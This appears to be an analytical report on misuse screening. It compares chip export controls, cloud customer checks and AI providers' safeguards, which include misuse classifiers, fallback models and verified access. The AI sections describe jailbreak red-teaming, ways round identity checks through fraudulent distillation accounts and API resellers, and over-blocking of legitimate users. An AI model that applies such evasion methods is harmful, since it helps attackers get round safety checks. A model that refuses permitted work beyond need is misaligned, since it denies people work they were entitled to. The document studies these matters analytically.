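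The people who allegedly arranged the false papers, one of whom sat on the board, were colleagues of the staff who received them. Red-flag guidance assumes that the seller's staff want to know the truth. A compliance officer could reasonably have been reassured by a senior vice president's support for a customer, when that support was a warning sign. In a reply quoted by The Stack, Super Micro called the alleged conduct "a contravention of the Company's policies and compliance controls" and described its compliance program as robust. The Justice Department's announcement doesn't explain how investigators found the scheme.

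### Shipments that needed no license

Some shipments could pass a careful check of the export rules. On October 1, 2026, agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes a three-count indictment that alleges false paperwork and shipments through third countries. The papers named Malaysia or Singapore. According to EconoTimes, exports to either country did not require a license at the time, so the papers looked valid when the goods left the United States.

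Another indictment concerns servers that went to Thailand. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reports that prosecutors accuse two US citizens and a Hong Kong national of buying the servers from a California hardware company, starting in mid-2023, and intending them for China. CRN thinks the unnamed company is probably Super Micro.

For sales like these, a seller who looks up the country and the buyer's name finds nothing wrong. To detect diversion, the seller needs to know whether the buyer really intends to install the machines in Malaysia or Thailand, and the evidence for that is in those countries.

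### Charges, pleas and convictions

News reports often treat accusations as facts. According to the headline of Faisal's article, $974 million in chips was traced to China, but that figure is the total from four cases. Of that, $160 million comes from a guilty plea in Houston and includes attempted exports. Nearly all of the rest consists of prosecutors' allegations.

| Case | Guilty pleas | Other defendants |
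|---|---|---|
| Houston | Hsu and Hao Global, October 2025 | Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan pleaded not guilty |
| Tampa | | Four people charged in November 2025 |
| Super Micro | Sun, October 2026 | Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang is at large |
| Thailand | | Three people charged in 2026 |
| Los Angeles | | Lui charged in October 2026 |

The Wire China reported the not-guilty pleas in Houston early in the case, and some defendants in the right-hand column may have had their cases decided since. EconoTimes mentions judgments and a ruling that excluded key evidence, but doesn't say which defendants they involved. It dates Sun's plea agreement to November 12, whereas China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026), summarizing Reuters, puts the plea on a Thursday in early October. Sun admitted four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice,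 and must testify if prosecutors ask.

What counts as diversion also changed while the cases were in progress. The Wire China points out that on the day the Justice Department announced the Houston arrests, the government was moving to allow sales to China of a chip that made up much of the haul.

Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people in August 2026 and allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips entered China. In November, Singapore charged an executive over the purchase of 917 servers. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* calls these servers "smuggled" in its headline, but its text describes questionable purchases of servers that may contain Nvidia chips.

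### Nvidia and Megaspeed

Nvidia's chips usually reach data centers inside servers that other companies build, often through a distributor or cloud company. The Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte traced some of its servers found in Shanghai to a customer in Malaysia and said it did not know how they had got to Shanghai. Nvidia is one step further back in the supply chain than Gigabyte. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Taipei in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion and that customers monitored themselves very carefully.

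Huang took a different position before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, saying he believed that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as the first time he had acknowledged smuggling to China. He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). Newsweek also reported that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

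The two positions can be reconciled, because a company that relies on its customers' monitoring will rarely receive evidence of diversion. Nvidia's legal duty covers what it knows or has reason to know, so it can meet that duty even if large numbers of chips go missing two sales later.

Senators focused on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought equipment from Nvidia. Malaysia is investigating whether AI hardware imported by a Megaspeed subsidiary later left the country, and Megaspeed has announced an inventory audit to account for all its restricted chips. The audit may clear the company, but the case still exposes a gap in the usual checks, because a seller that had tracked where its chips were would already know most of the answer. Given the Super Micro case, the audit's value will also depend on whether the auditors see the machines running.

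The committee also asked about Huang's undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, whom US intelligence officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. PBS News reports that Huang disputes this. Even if the suspicion is unfounded, a bank would treat a personal tie between its chief executive and a customer as a reason to have the account independently reviewed. Nvidia announced on November 30 that it would appoint a compliance officer who reports to both the board and Huang.

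### Licenses for five more countries

On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department announced that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need a license unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. Until then, sellers could export these chips to most of the world without one. The law firm Miller Chevalier explained that when the government withdrew a broader licensing plan in May 2025, sales reverted to earlier rules, which required no license for many destinations.

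The change moves the decision from the seller to the government, which can compare applications from competing sellers. A smuggler refused by one server maker can no longer simply try another. The change also closes the route prosecutors describe in the Los Angeles case, where the seller only had to name Malaysia or Singapore.

It would have done little about the Houston shipments, because the exporters declared the chips as adapters and sent some of them toward Canada. One invoice in the New Jersey warehouse named Australia. The exemption for American buyers could also be a weak point. Hao Global was based in Texas and Janford in Florida, and the company Yuan ran in Virginia belonged to a firm in Beijing. The exemption will work only if officials check who owns the buyer, as BIS already advises sellers to do. Trade moved from Russia to Kyrgyzstan within months, which suggests that new routes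 will appear quickly.

### Sales that leave no record

All of these cases concern sales that went through, so we can learn from them how screening failed but not how often it fails. Suppose 100 smugglers approach chip sellers, the sellers turn away 90, and the government later catches half of the other ten. Five cases reach court. Five would also reach court if only ten smugglers tried, the sellers turned none away, and the government again caught half, but the sellers' detection rate would be zero instead of 90%.

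Records of refused sales would distinguish these possibilities, but few exist because an exporter, unlike a bank, can drop a suspicious sale without telling anyone. The buyer may also stop responding after the first awkward question, and then even the seller won't know whether it deterred a smuggler or lost an honest customer.

The cases also provide little evidence about false alarms. A realtor with 400 chips is easy to flag in hindsight, but there is no published count of the honest new cloud companies that sellers have questioned or refused.

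Some schemes are also easier to prosecute than others. The American cases involve people who lived in the United States or goods that passed through it. A diversion that began with a lawful sale in Asia and involved nobody in America would be harder to prosecute. So the methods in the court record, such as relabeling in a New Jersey warehouse, may be overrepresented.

In the Houston case, a shell company and a forged certificate were enough to buy the chips, and the smugglers lost a shipment only after agents interviewed the warehouse operator. Faisal is therefore wrong to take the prosecutions as a sign that these methods no longer suffice.

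Randomly checking chips already sold would give a much more useful estimate of the diversion rate than counting arrests. If inspectors picked 300 servers at random from those sold to a region, switched on each one and found all of them in place, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% were missing. Inspectors would have to choose the servers themselves and give little notice, since the alleged preparations in the Super Micro warehouse preceded a visit the buyer expected.

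### What a cloud vendor can see

A Chinese company that can't buy advanced American chips may be able to rent them. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Senator Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using such chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Only data crosses a border, so there are no boxes, labels or customs forms to inspect.

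On the other hand, the seller of a chip sees the customer briefly, while a cloud vendor sees it every day.

| What the vendor can observe | What it may reveal | How a customer could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address and company documents | Matches with restricted lists; foreign ownership | Use a front company or a reseller |
| Card or bank account, and login addresses | The payer's country; links between accounts | Have someone else pay; connect through another country |
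| Type and number of chips, and hours of use | The scale of the work | Split it among accounts or vendors |
| Power use and traffic between chips | Whether the customer is training a model or running a finished one | Alter the pattern, at some cost in speed |

A cloud vendor normally doesn't look at the customer's code, data or results. Contracts and privacy law restrict this, customers may encrypt their data, and companies would hesitate to rent from a vendor that read their trade secrets. A cluster of 5,000 chips could show the same traffic pattern whether it was training a model for drug research or for a weapons laboratory. A model provider, by contrast, can screen prompts and outputs.

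Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that vendors can nevertheless determine what type of work is running and how much computing it has used, mostly from information they already hold. Both are comparatively hard to fake, because training a large model takes an enormous number of calculations whatever name is on the account, and the vendor's own meters record them for billing.

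### Checking customers who rent

Egan and Heim (2023) proposed a scheme based on these facts, with customer checks borrowed from banking, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. The government and industry would set a threshold of computing power high enough to exempt ordinary customers, and would adjust it as technology advances. Vendors would verify the identity of customers above the threshold, keep records and report high-risk ones. The government would have to build the expertise to run the scheme and persuade other countries to adopt something similar, because customers could otherwise rent computing power in countries without such a scheme.

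Their main argument for controlling access to rented chips is that the controls can be more precise. A seller can't undo a chip sale, but a cloud vendor can limit how much computing a customer uses and cut off access at any time. Screening mistakes therefore do less harm, because the vendor can let a doubtful customer start small and can restore access to an innocent customer who was cut off.

The threshold also helps with the base-rate problem. A vendor with 100,000 customers might have only 50 that rent more than 1,000 advanced chips at once. Staff couldn't examine all 100,000 by hand, but they could examine those 50, including their owners and sources of funding, for a tiny fraction of what those customers pay. Small customers would go unexamined, which is reasonable if the worry is the training of very powerful models but a serious gap if it is hacking or fraud, which need far less computing.

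Any threshold gives customers a reason to split their use into amounts below it, which is called structuring. If the limit is 1,000 chips, a customer can open ten accounts with 900 chips each or rent from ten vendors. Vendors can look for accounts that share a payer or an owner, but they can't see each other's customers. A training run is harder to split than a cash deposit because the chips have to exchange data constantly over very fast connections, and spreading them across several companies' buildings slows the work. Running a finished model is easy to split, so the threshold would be much less effective there.

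In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. The companies would collect customers' names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses. They would also report foreign customers whose transactions could lead to the training of a large AI model capable of aiding cyberattacks. A company could get an exemption from the identity rules by running a program to detect and respond to red flags for abuse.

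Comments closed in April 2024, and the department did not issue a final rule that year or the next. The proposal was based on two orders. President Trump revoked one, an October 2023 executive order on AI, in January 2025. The other, a 2021 order on foreign abuse of cloud services, dates from the end of his first term.

### Remote access and the law

American export law developed around goods that move, so it does not fit well when a company rents out a chip that stays in Malaysia. The May 2025 guidance addresses this indirectly. It warns that a supplier may need a license to sell chips to a cloud company, and an American may need one to assist it, if they know it will train AI models "for or on behalf of" companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. They must also know that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, which narrows the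 rule considerably. The law firm Hughes Hubbard reads "for or on behalf of" broadly, as covering indirect help.

Ordinary commercial training for a Chinese company therefore falls outside these provisions. Yet BIS treats it as a red flag when a cloud company can't affirm that none of its users is headquartered in China, and it suggests that sellers get the cloud company to promise not to train models for such users. A cloud company with lawful Chinese customers will always raise this flag. The seller then has to find out what those customers do with the chips, which even the cloud company normally can't see.

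BIS may also add a foreign company to the Entity List for training models that could support Chinese military intelligence, even if the company broke no export rule. A cloud company that needs a steady supply of American chips has good reason to fear this penalty. It can't protect itself by checking customers against lists, because BIS may object to a customer that isn't on any.

Congress has considered a more direct approach, the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026. It would let the Commerce Department control remote use of restricted chips as it controls their export. At the hearing in December, Scott listed "remote access workarounds" among the ways companies evade or violate the controls.

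## How AI model providers screen for misuse

A model provider sees far more of what its customers do than a chip seller or a cloud vendor does, because its computers receive every request as readable text and send every answer. Customers can lie about their purpose, but they still have to ask for what they want.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, screen in layers:

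| Layer | What the provider examines | Closest equivalent at a bank | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account checks | Identity, organization, location | KYC checks and list matching | No account, or fewer models to choose from |
| Misuse classifiers | Each prompt and answer | None, since banks rarely know what a payment buys | A refusal, or an answer from a weaker model |
| Account review | Repeated flags, and patterns across requests and accounts | Transaction monitoring | Restricted access |
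| Human investigation | Stored conversations and links between accounts | Staff who decide whether to file a SAR | Restored access, or a ban |

Account checks work like a checklist because they compare facts about the customer with fixed requirements. Account review also works like a checklist when it compares the number of flags with a threshold, although the flags come from classifiers that analyze content. Human investigators read the content themselves, if the company has kept it.

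Anthropic's June 2026 announcement of its most capable models at the time, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, introduced a rule that the company will keep all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including that of business customers. The company wants the data to find attacks that extend over many requests and to identify false positives. It promised not to train models on the data and to log every time an employee looks at it. The DNB study showed that records of false alarms are worth keeping, but 30 days is short. An investigator who gets a tip in the autumn about something that happened in the spring will usually find that the text has been deleted.

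In April 2025, OpenAI introduced identity verification for organizations that use its models through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests directly. Its stated aim was "to mitigate unsafe use of AI." Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew (2025) that this was a "baby step" and that anyone who thought it was enough had "a false sense of security." The shell company experiments also suggest that identity checks are not enough. A passport copy, if genuine, shows who opened the account but very little about what that person intends to do.

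### How a classifier reads a conversation

Anthropic calls its main misuse classifiers "constitutional" because they are based on a written constitution, a set of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not help with. One rule might allow help with college chemistry homework and forbid help with making chemical weapons. Anthropic uses the rules to generate artificial examples of allowed and forbidden exchanges and trains the classifier on them. The constitution resembles a red-flag checklist, but the classifier assesses the exchange as a whole, as JevRisk did with bank customers, rather than counting matches.

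The classifiers are mainly meant to stop jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to answer questions its safety training would otherwise make it refuse. The worst kind is a universal jailbreak, which works on most questions in a field, so whoever finds one can ask about every step of building a weapon.

The first version of the classifiers, from early 2025, cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests. It also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that this version raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals.

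Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the successor, which works in stages:

1. While the model writes its answer, it computes large sets of internal numbers called activations. A "linear probe" multiplies these by learned weights and adds them up to get a score for harmfulness. It smooths the score over neighboring words, so that a single alarming word does not set it off.
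2. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, a separate small language model that reads the question and the answer together.
3. The system combines the two scores, giving the probe 55% of the weight, and blocks the answer if the total is too high.

The probe reuses numbers that the model has already computed, so it adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe for a medium-sized open model needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word). Even a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

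The first stage can be oversensitive because users never notice when it sends an exchange to the second. In a month of real traffic, the first-stage probe escalated 5.5% of exchanges, and the full system would have refused 0.05%.

Cunningham and colleagues also checked whether the two stages make independent errors, which layered review needs to work well. The probe's scores agreed less closely with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and pairing the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than pairing two classifiers. A plausible reason is that the probe works from the model's internal state and the classifier from the text.

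### What the tests measured

Cunningham and colleagues paid outsiders to attack four safeguard designs. The testers had to find a single method for getting answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if, for more than five of the questions, it produced answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

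| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Per 100,000 attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost compared with the earlier design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, checking prompts and answers separately | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage, with a small classifier first | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 28% |
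| Two-stage, with a probe first | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The cost saving is large and clear, but the gain in robustness is much less certain because testers found so few vulnerabilities. If the last design were exactly as vulnerable as the one above it, testers would have found an average of 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about half the time. Even if it were only as good as the earlier design, a result this favorable would have had about a 12% chance of occurring. The researchers also changed the questions and the payments to testers partway through the series, which makes the rows harder to compare.

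Cunningham and colleagues emphasize that nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system, meaning one that drew detailed enough answers to all eight questions. But they also define a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the questions. The one high-risk attack on the final system worked on at least six, so it comes very close to meeting that definition. Experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design without the probe, although they needed a great deal of effort and automated tools.

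The 0.05% is the share of all queries that the classifiers would have refused. It is close to the false positive rate, because real attempts to build weapons are so rare that almost all of those queries must be innocent. The researchers measured it in December 2025 in a "shadow" test, where the classifiers scored real queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking any.

Anthropic's summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, describes the new system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. This overstates the improvement, because the older figure is a share of conversations and the newer one is a share of queries, and a conversation usually contains several queries. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, the earlier type of design refused 0.073% of real traffic, so the drop was about a third. Two intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

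Suppose 10 of a million exchanges are real attempts to get help with a weapon, and the classifiers stop nine of them. They also stop about 491 innocent ones, so 98% of the alerts are false, a higher share than bankers complain about. But false alerts are a much smaller problem here than in banking, because the system acts without waiting for an analyst to review each one, and a wrongly blocked chemist loses one answer and can rephrase the question.

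The paper's closest figure to a detection rate comes from about 7,000 stored attack attempts, all by people whose earlier attacks had not been used to train the classifiers. About 1.4% of these attempts succeeded when only the probe screened them. As in the tests on old bank records, the attackers could not react to the new system.

### Topics, signals and thresholds

According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's biology safeguards also have two tiers. The first is a fast classifier that determines only whether a conversation is about biology. If it is, a second classifier that uses more compute examines the content. Anthropic's probe, by contrast, checks for signs of a jailbreak or harmful content from the start.

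A topic filter closely resembles a traditional red flag. Few requests for help with a biological weapon can avoid the subject of biology, so a match on that topic is a good reason to look more closely. It would be useless as a reason to refuse, because nearly everyone who asks about biology is innocent. The Institute for Financial Integrity gave banks similar advice on vague indicators.

To limit hacking misuse, OpenAI trained its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse plainly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and uses automated classifiers to look for signs of suspicious activity, according to its announcement of a program for verified security workers. OpenAI warned that these measures could affect legitimate developers and security professionals while it adjusted them. According to a software developer's blog post, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), OpenAI's coding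 tool sends flagged requests to GPT-5.2, an older model with weaker hacking skills, and notifies the user. After repeated flags, the older model answers everything from that account until the user gets verified or the restriction ends.

Account thresholds turn a content classifier into transaction monitoring. OpenAI tells developers that it may limit access for accounts that meet certain thresholds while it reviews their activity. It expects this to affect only a small portion of traffic.

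Thresholds of this kind fall hardest on penetration testers, whom companies pay to look for weaknesses in their systems. Suppose a classifier flags 20% of a tester's requests and 0.05% of an ordinary programmer's. A rule that restricts any account with five flags in 100 requests would stop almost every tester and almost no programmers. It would also stop attackers, whose requests look like the testers'. Waiting for more flags would not separate testers from attackers, because each new flag reflects the same fact, that the person spends the day trying to break into computers. Clemen and Winkler's result on dependent sources applies here almost directly. The provider needs a different kind of evidence, such as who the person is and who hired them.

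### When the screen covers a whole subject

Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is the best-documented case of a provider choosing to over-block. The release included classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier detected such a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user got a notice. Anthropic reported that these "fallbacks" occurred in less than 5% of sessions on average, and said it had tuned the classifiers to be stricter than ideal.

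The gap between 5% of sessions and 0.05% of queries arises partly because a session can contain many queries. But even at 20 queries a session, a rate of 0.05% would affect at most 1% of sessions. Most of the gap probably comes from the newer classifiers' broader scope. Anthropic's older classifiers blocked a narrow selection of questions about biological weapons, whereas Fable 5's classifiers diverted most requests about biology and chemistry. The company said it made the change because it worried about well-funded groups seeking help with risky research outside the narrow selection, and because its models had become much better at real laboratory problems.

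Falling back to an older model is a milder penalty than refusing a request, which is partly why Anthropic could tolerate so many classifier mistakes. The fallback works only if the older model's help is not itself dangerous. Anthropic found that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests because the classifiers kept switching to Opus 4.8.

Users still complained that harmless requests set off the safeguards, sometimes stopping work midway, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to its predecessor, Opus 4.8. On a benchmark called ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. Benchmarks are harder and odder than everyday requests, so this is weak evidence of the rate for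 ordinary users, but it does mean that independent testers were partly measuring Opus 4.8.

### Jailbreak tests and what followed them

Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic had good evidence that the safeguards would hold. The classifiers stopped the model from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks, though nobody in that test tried to evade them. Paid outsiders spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Fable 5 also complied with none of an outside partner's harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, even when the partner combined them with any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. The only warning was that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a short testing window.

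Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5, within weeks, and restored it by July 1. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a jailbreak technique had prompted US export controls and that a new classifier blocked it "in over 99% of cases." The technique may not have been universal, so the earlier tests may have been accurate within their scope. But 1,000 hours of testing by a limited group evidently did not establish what a much larger public would find.

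The 99% detection rate is for one known method and doesn't measure how well the provider would detect others. A provider that has examples of an attack can train a classifier on them, so it should expect a high detection rate for that attack. Banks' tests just below their own thresholds have the same weakness.

When Anthropic brought the models back, it said the new classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. It added that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong.

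Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology safeguards in August, after rewriting the classifier's constitution over several weeks. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that fallbacks on biology fell by about 85% in testing. Fable 5 now answers most questions about lab results, symptoms or schoolwork, but virology and toxicology remain restricted. Constantin explains that the boundary is hard to draw because the same work can be used for good or harm. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom.

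An 85% cut in fallbacks does not show how much protection, if any, Anthropic gave up. Suppose two of every 1,000 fallbacks before the update came from someone dangerous. An 85% cut leaves 150 fallbacks. If both dangerous requests are still among them, the company has removed 850 false alarms without losing any detection. If only one is, it now misses half of the dangerous requests it used to catch.

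Anthropic wrote that the hacking classifiers on a later version, Fable 5.1, would still block some harmless uses "out of an abundance of caution." They produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but were more likely to trigger than those on the less capable Opus 5.

### Hidden and visible safeguards

For a time, Anthropic also used safeguards that acted without telling the user. It apologized and called hiding them "the wrong tradeoff" in a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The company said that hidden safeguards could be narrower and so produce very few false positives. It said that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so keeping them robust means accepting more mistakes until the classifiers improve.

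This is a rare public account of the choice between secret and published rules that Hardt and colleagues discussed. A jailbreaker can learn from each refusal whether the last attempt came closer. A hidden safeguard removes that signal for jailbreakers and honest users alike, and the honest users get a worse answer and blame the model or themselves. A user who sees a fallback notice can appeal, and Anthropic invites people to report wrongly flagged requests, but the subject of a mistaken SAR has no such option.

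### Verified access

Both companies respond to over-blocking by letting some customers prove who they are and then relaxing the classifiers for them. Findley and colleagues found that banks skipped this step of asking for more evidence.

Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names. Fable is available to everyone, with safeguards in place. Mythos has some of those safeguards lifted, and at first it was available only to a group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies chosen in collaboration with the US government. Anthropic planned to lift safeguards by field, so a biology researcher would have the biology restrictions removed but not the hacking ones. Organizations apply for the latest version through one of two verification programs, for life sciences or cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

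OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with an automated identity check. It later added higher tiers for people willing to do more to show that they are defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI may ask applicants about their organization, its security skills and the defensive work they plan to do, and it says approval is not automatic. The tiers are now called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. A Blue approval applies only to a particular person or service, in a particular workspace or project, using a particular model and product, and Red requires a separate approval.

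The conditions OpenAI lists for individuals include hardware security keys, which are small physical devices used to log in. This is a sensible precaution because an account with fewer restrictions than others is worth stealing, and checking the owner's identity does not stop a thief from using the account.

Verification supplies evidence that the classifiers lack. A penetration tester's requests look like an attacker's, but the tester has an employer, clients and a work history, which are hard to fake. Whether verification programs work therefore depends on how thoroughly reviewers check applicants' claims. GAO's undercover buyers, for example, used fictitious papers to get past sellers.

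The other risk is refusing legitimate users. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a security researcher reports passing Anthropic's verification instantly. OpenAI's identity check also succeeded, but the application failed with a message that the person could not be verified or was ineligible. Support staff said they could not escalate the case, and the researcher suspected a bug. This is one person's account, and OpenAI may have had a reason it did not share, but the complaint resembles those of people whom banks turn away without explanation. Students, hobbyists and freelancers will probably have the most trouble, since they do real security work but have the least paperwork to prove it.

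### Twenty-four thousand accounts

A classifier that reads one conversation at a time cannot detect some misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic objected that the three companies had distilled Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which generated over 16 million exchanges and violated its terms of service and regional restrictions.

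These remain allegations. Fortune (2026) reported them as such, and none of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed published its account.

The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. A programmer could get through that many in a few weeks, so volume alone would not have made a typical account stand out. Neither would the content, if the requests were for things like solving a math problem or fixing some code. Whether such requests are misuse depends on where the answers go, which the provider cannot see. The maker of the missile-guidance chip that GAO's investigators bought could not see where its product went either.

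Splitting the work among many accounts resembles structuring, and it can be detected in a similar way, by looking for what the accounts have in common. The account checks had let all 24,000 accounts through. TechInformed's summary of Anthropic's post mentions clusters of fraudulent accounts and a consistent technical setup behind the campaigns, which suggests that Anthropic detected the campaigns through links between accounts rather than through anything a user wrote.

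OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Anthropic responded four months later, when it launched Fable 5 and added distillation to the subjects its classifiers cover. An older model now answers requests that look like part of a distillation campaign, so the copier still gets useful output, but not from Fable 5.

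### Resold access and open models

On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. It attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to freely available hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

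Resellers get around a provider's identity checks by opening accounts and selling access to others. The provider may have correctly verified the reseller's identity and still know nothing about the people sending the requests. Nominees similarly hide the owners of shell companies, and distributors in Kyrgyzstan hid the final buyers of Western electronics. The provider's classifiers still screen every request, which limits what a reseller's customers can get. But if the provider bans the account, the reseller loses it and the attacker can buy access from another reseller.

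Developers publish open models for anyone to download. An attacker who runs one on their own computer has no provider to read the prompts or keep them for 30 days. The NCSC did not say how many attackers use each route, which matters because better account screening would help with resellers but not with open models.

The agency also noted that the weaknesses attackers exploited were not new and that the tools gave them no capability they would otherwise lack. For this kind of crime, an attacker refused by the best model may lose little by switching to a cheaper one. That would not be true of biological weapons if Anthropic is right that Fable 5 could offer help that people "could not find anywhere else."

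### The pause of November 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for laws to slow the development of the most capable models. Amodei (2026) argued that whether people can misuse an AI system depends on the safeguards its developers put in place and how they test them. He also disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

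This pause on releases is separate from a six-week delay, though Johnson's article treats them as one decision. Lotz (2026) explains in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the delay applies to the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Anthropic wanted that time mainly to protect the new model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. The pause on releases depends on the classifiers and has no fixed end. It applies to new models, so Fable 5.2, released three weeks earlier, stays on sale.

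Amodei was arguing for rules that would also bind competitors, and the announcement helped his case. But the company was postponing launches less than two weeks after its stock market debut, and because such delays cost money, the statement is more credible than an expression of concern alone would be. Few banks have ever said publicly that their monitoring was not good enough for a product they were about to sell.

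The pause is consistent with the strong results that Cunningham and colleagues published in January, which concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and came from older, weaker models. The same detection rate becomes less acceptable as models improve, because each missed request can do more damage. Fable 5's classifiers also had to cover hacking, where legitimate and criminal requests are much harder to tell apart and far more people have a motive to misuse the model.

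### Figures that nobody has published

The published measurements cover refusals on ordinary traffic, added cost and resistance to paid attackers, but not the base rate of misuse. Without that rate, an outsider can't work out what share of flags are correct. The 98% in the example above depends on the assumption that 10 exchanges in a million are genuine attempts. If 1,000 in a million were, most of the flags would be correct.

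AI companies, like banks, have no record of the cases they miss. Paid attackers help to fill this gap because the company knows that all their attempts are attacks. But the rate of 0.5 successes per 100,000 attempts comes from people working on eight set questions under a bounty's rules, so it does not show how many real offenders get through. An offender who needs an answer to only one question does not need a universal jailbreak.

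No outside body has published an audit of how the classifiers perform on live traffic. The British and American government institutes tested whether experts could break the safeguards, not how often the safeguards miss misuse by real users or stop innocent ones. Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including the research organizations METR and SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, what it calls "employee-like access." They could, in principle, draw a random sample of stored conversations and count the misuse that no classifier had flagged.

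## What the record predicts for AI misuse monitoring

A random audit of stored conversations would directly measure how well AI screening works. Until someone publishes one, the best forecast comes from comparing AI companies with banks and exporters. Seven conditions explain much of how well screening worked at those firms. The table shows whether each condition should make an AI company's results better or worse than those of a bank's transaction monitoring.

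| Condition | Model provider | Chip seller | Cloud vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Worse: very few forbidden requests among billions | Better: few large buyers, and probably a larger share of diverters | Better for the largest customers, no better for the rest |
| What the screener sees | Better: every request and answer | Mixed: the goods and the address, but only until delivery | Mixed: the amount of computing, but not its purpose |
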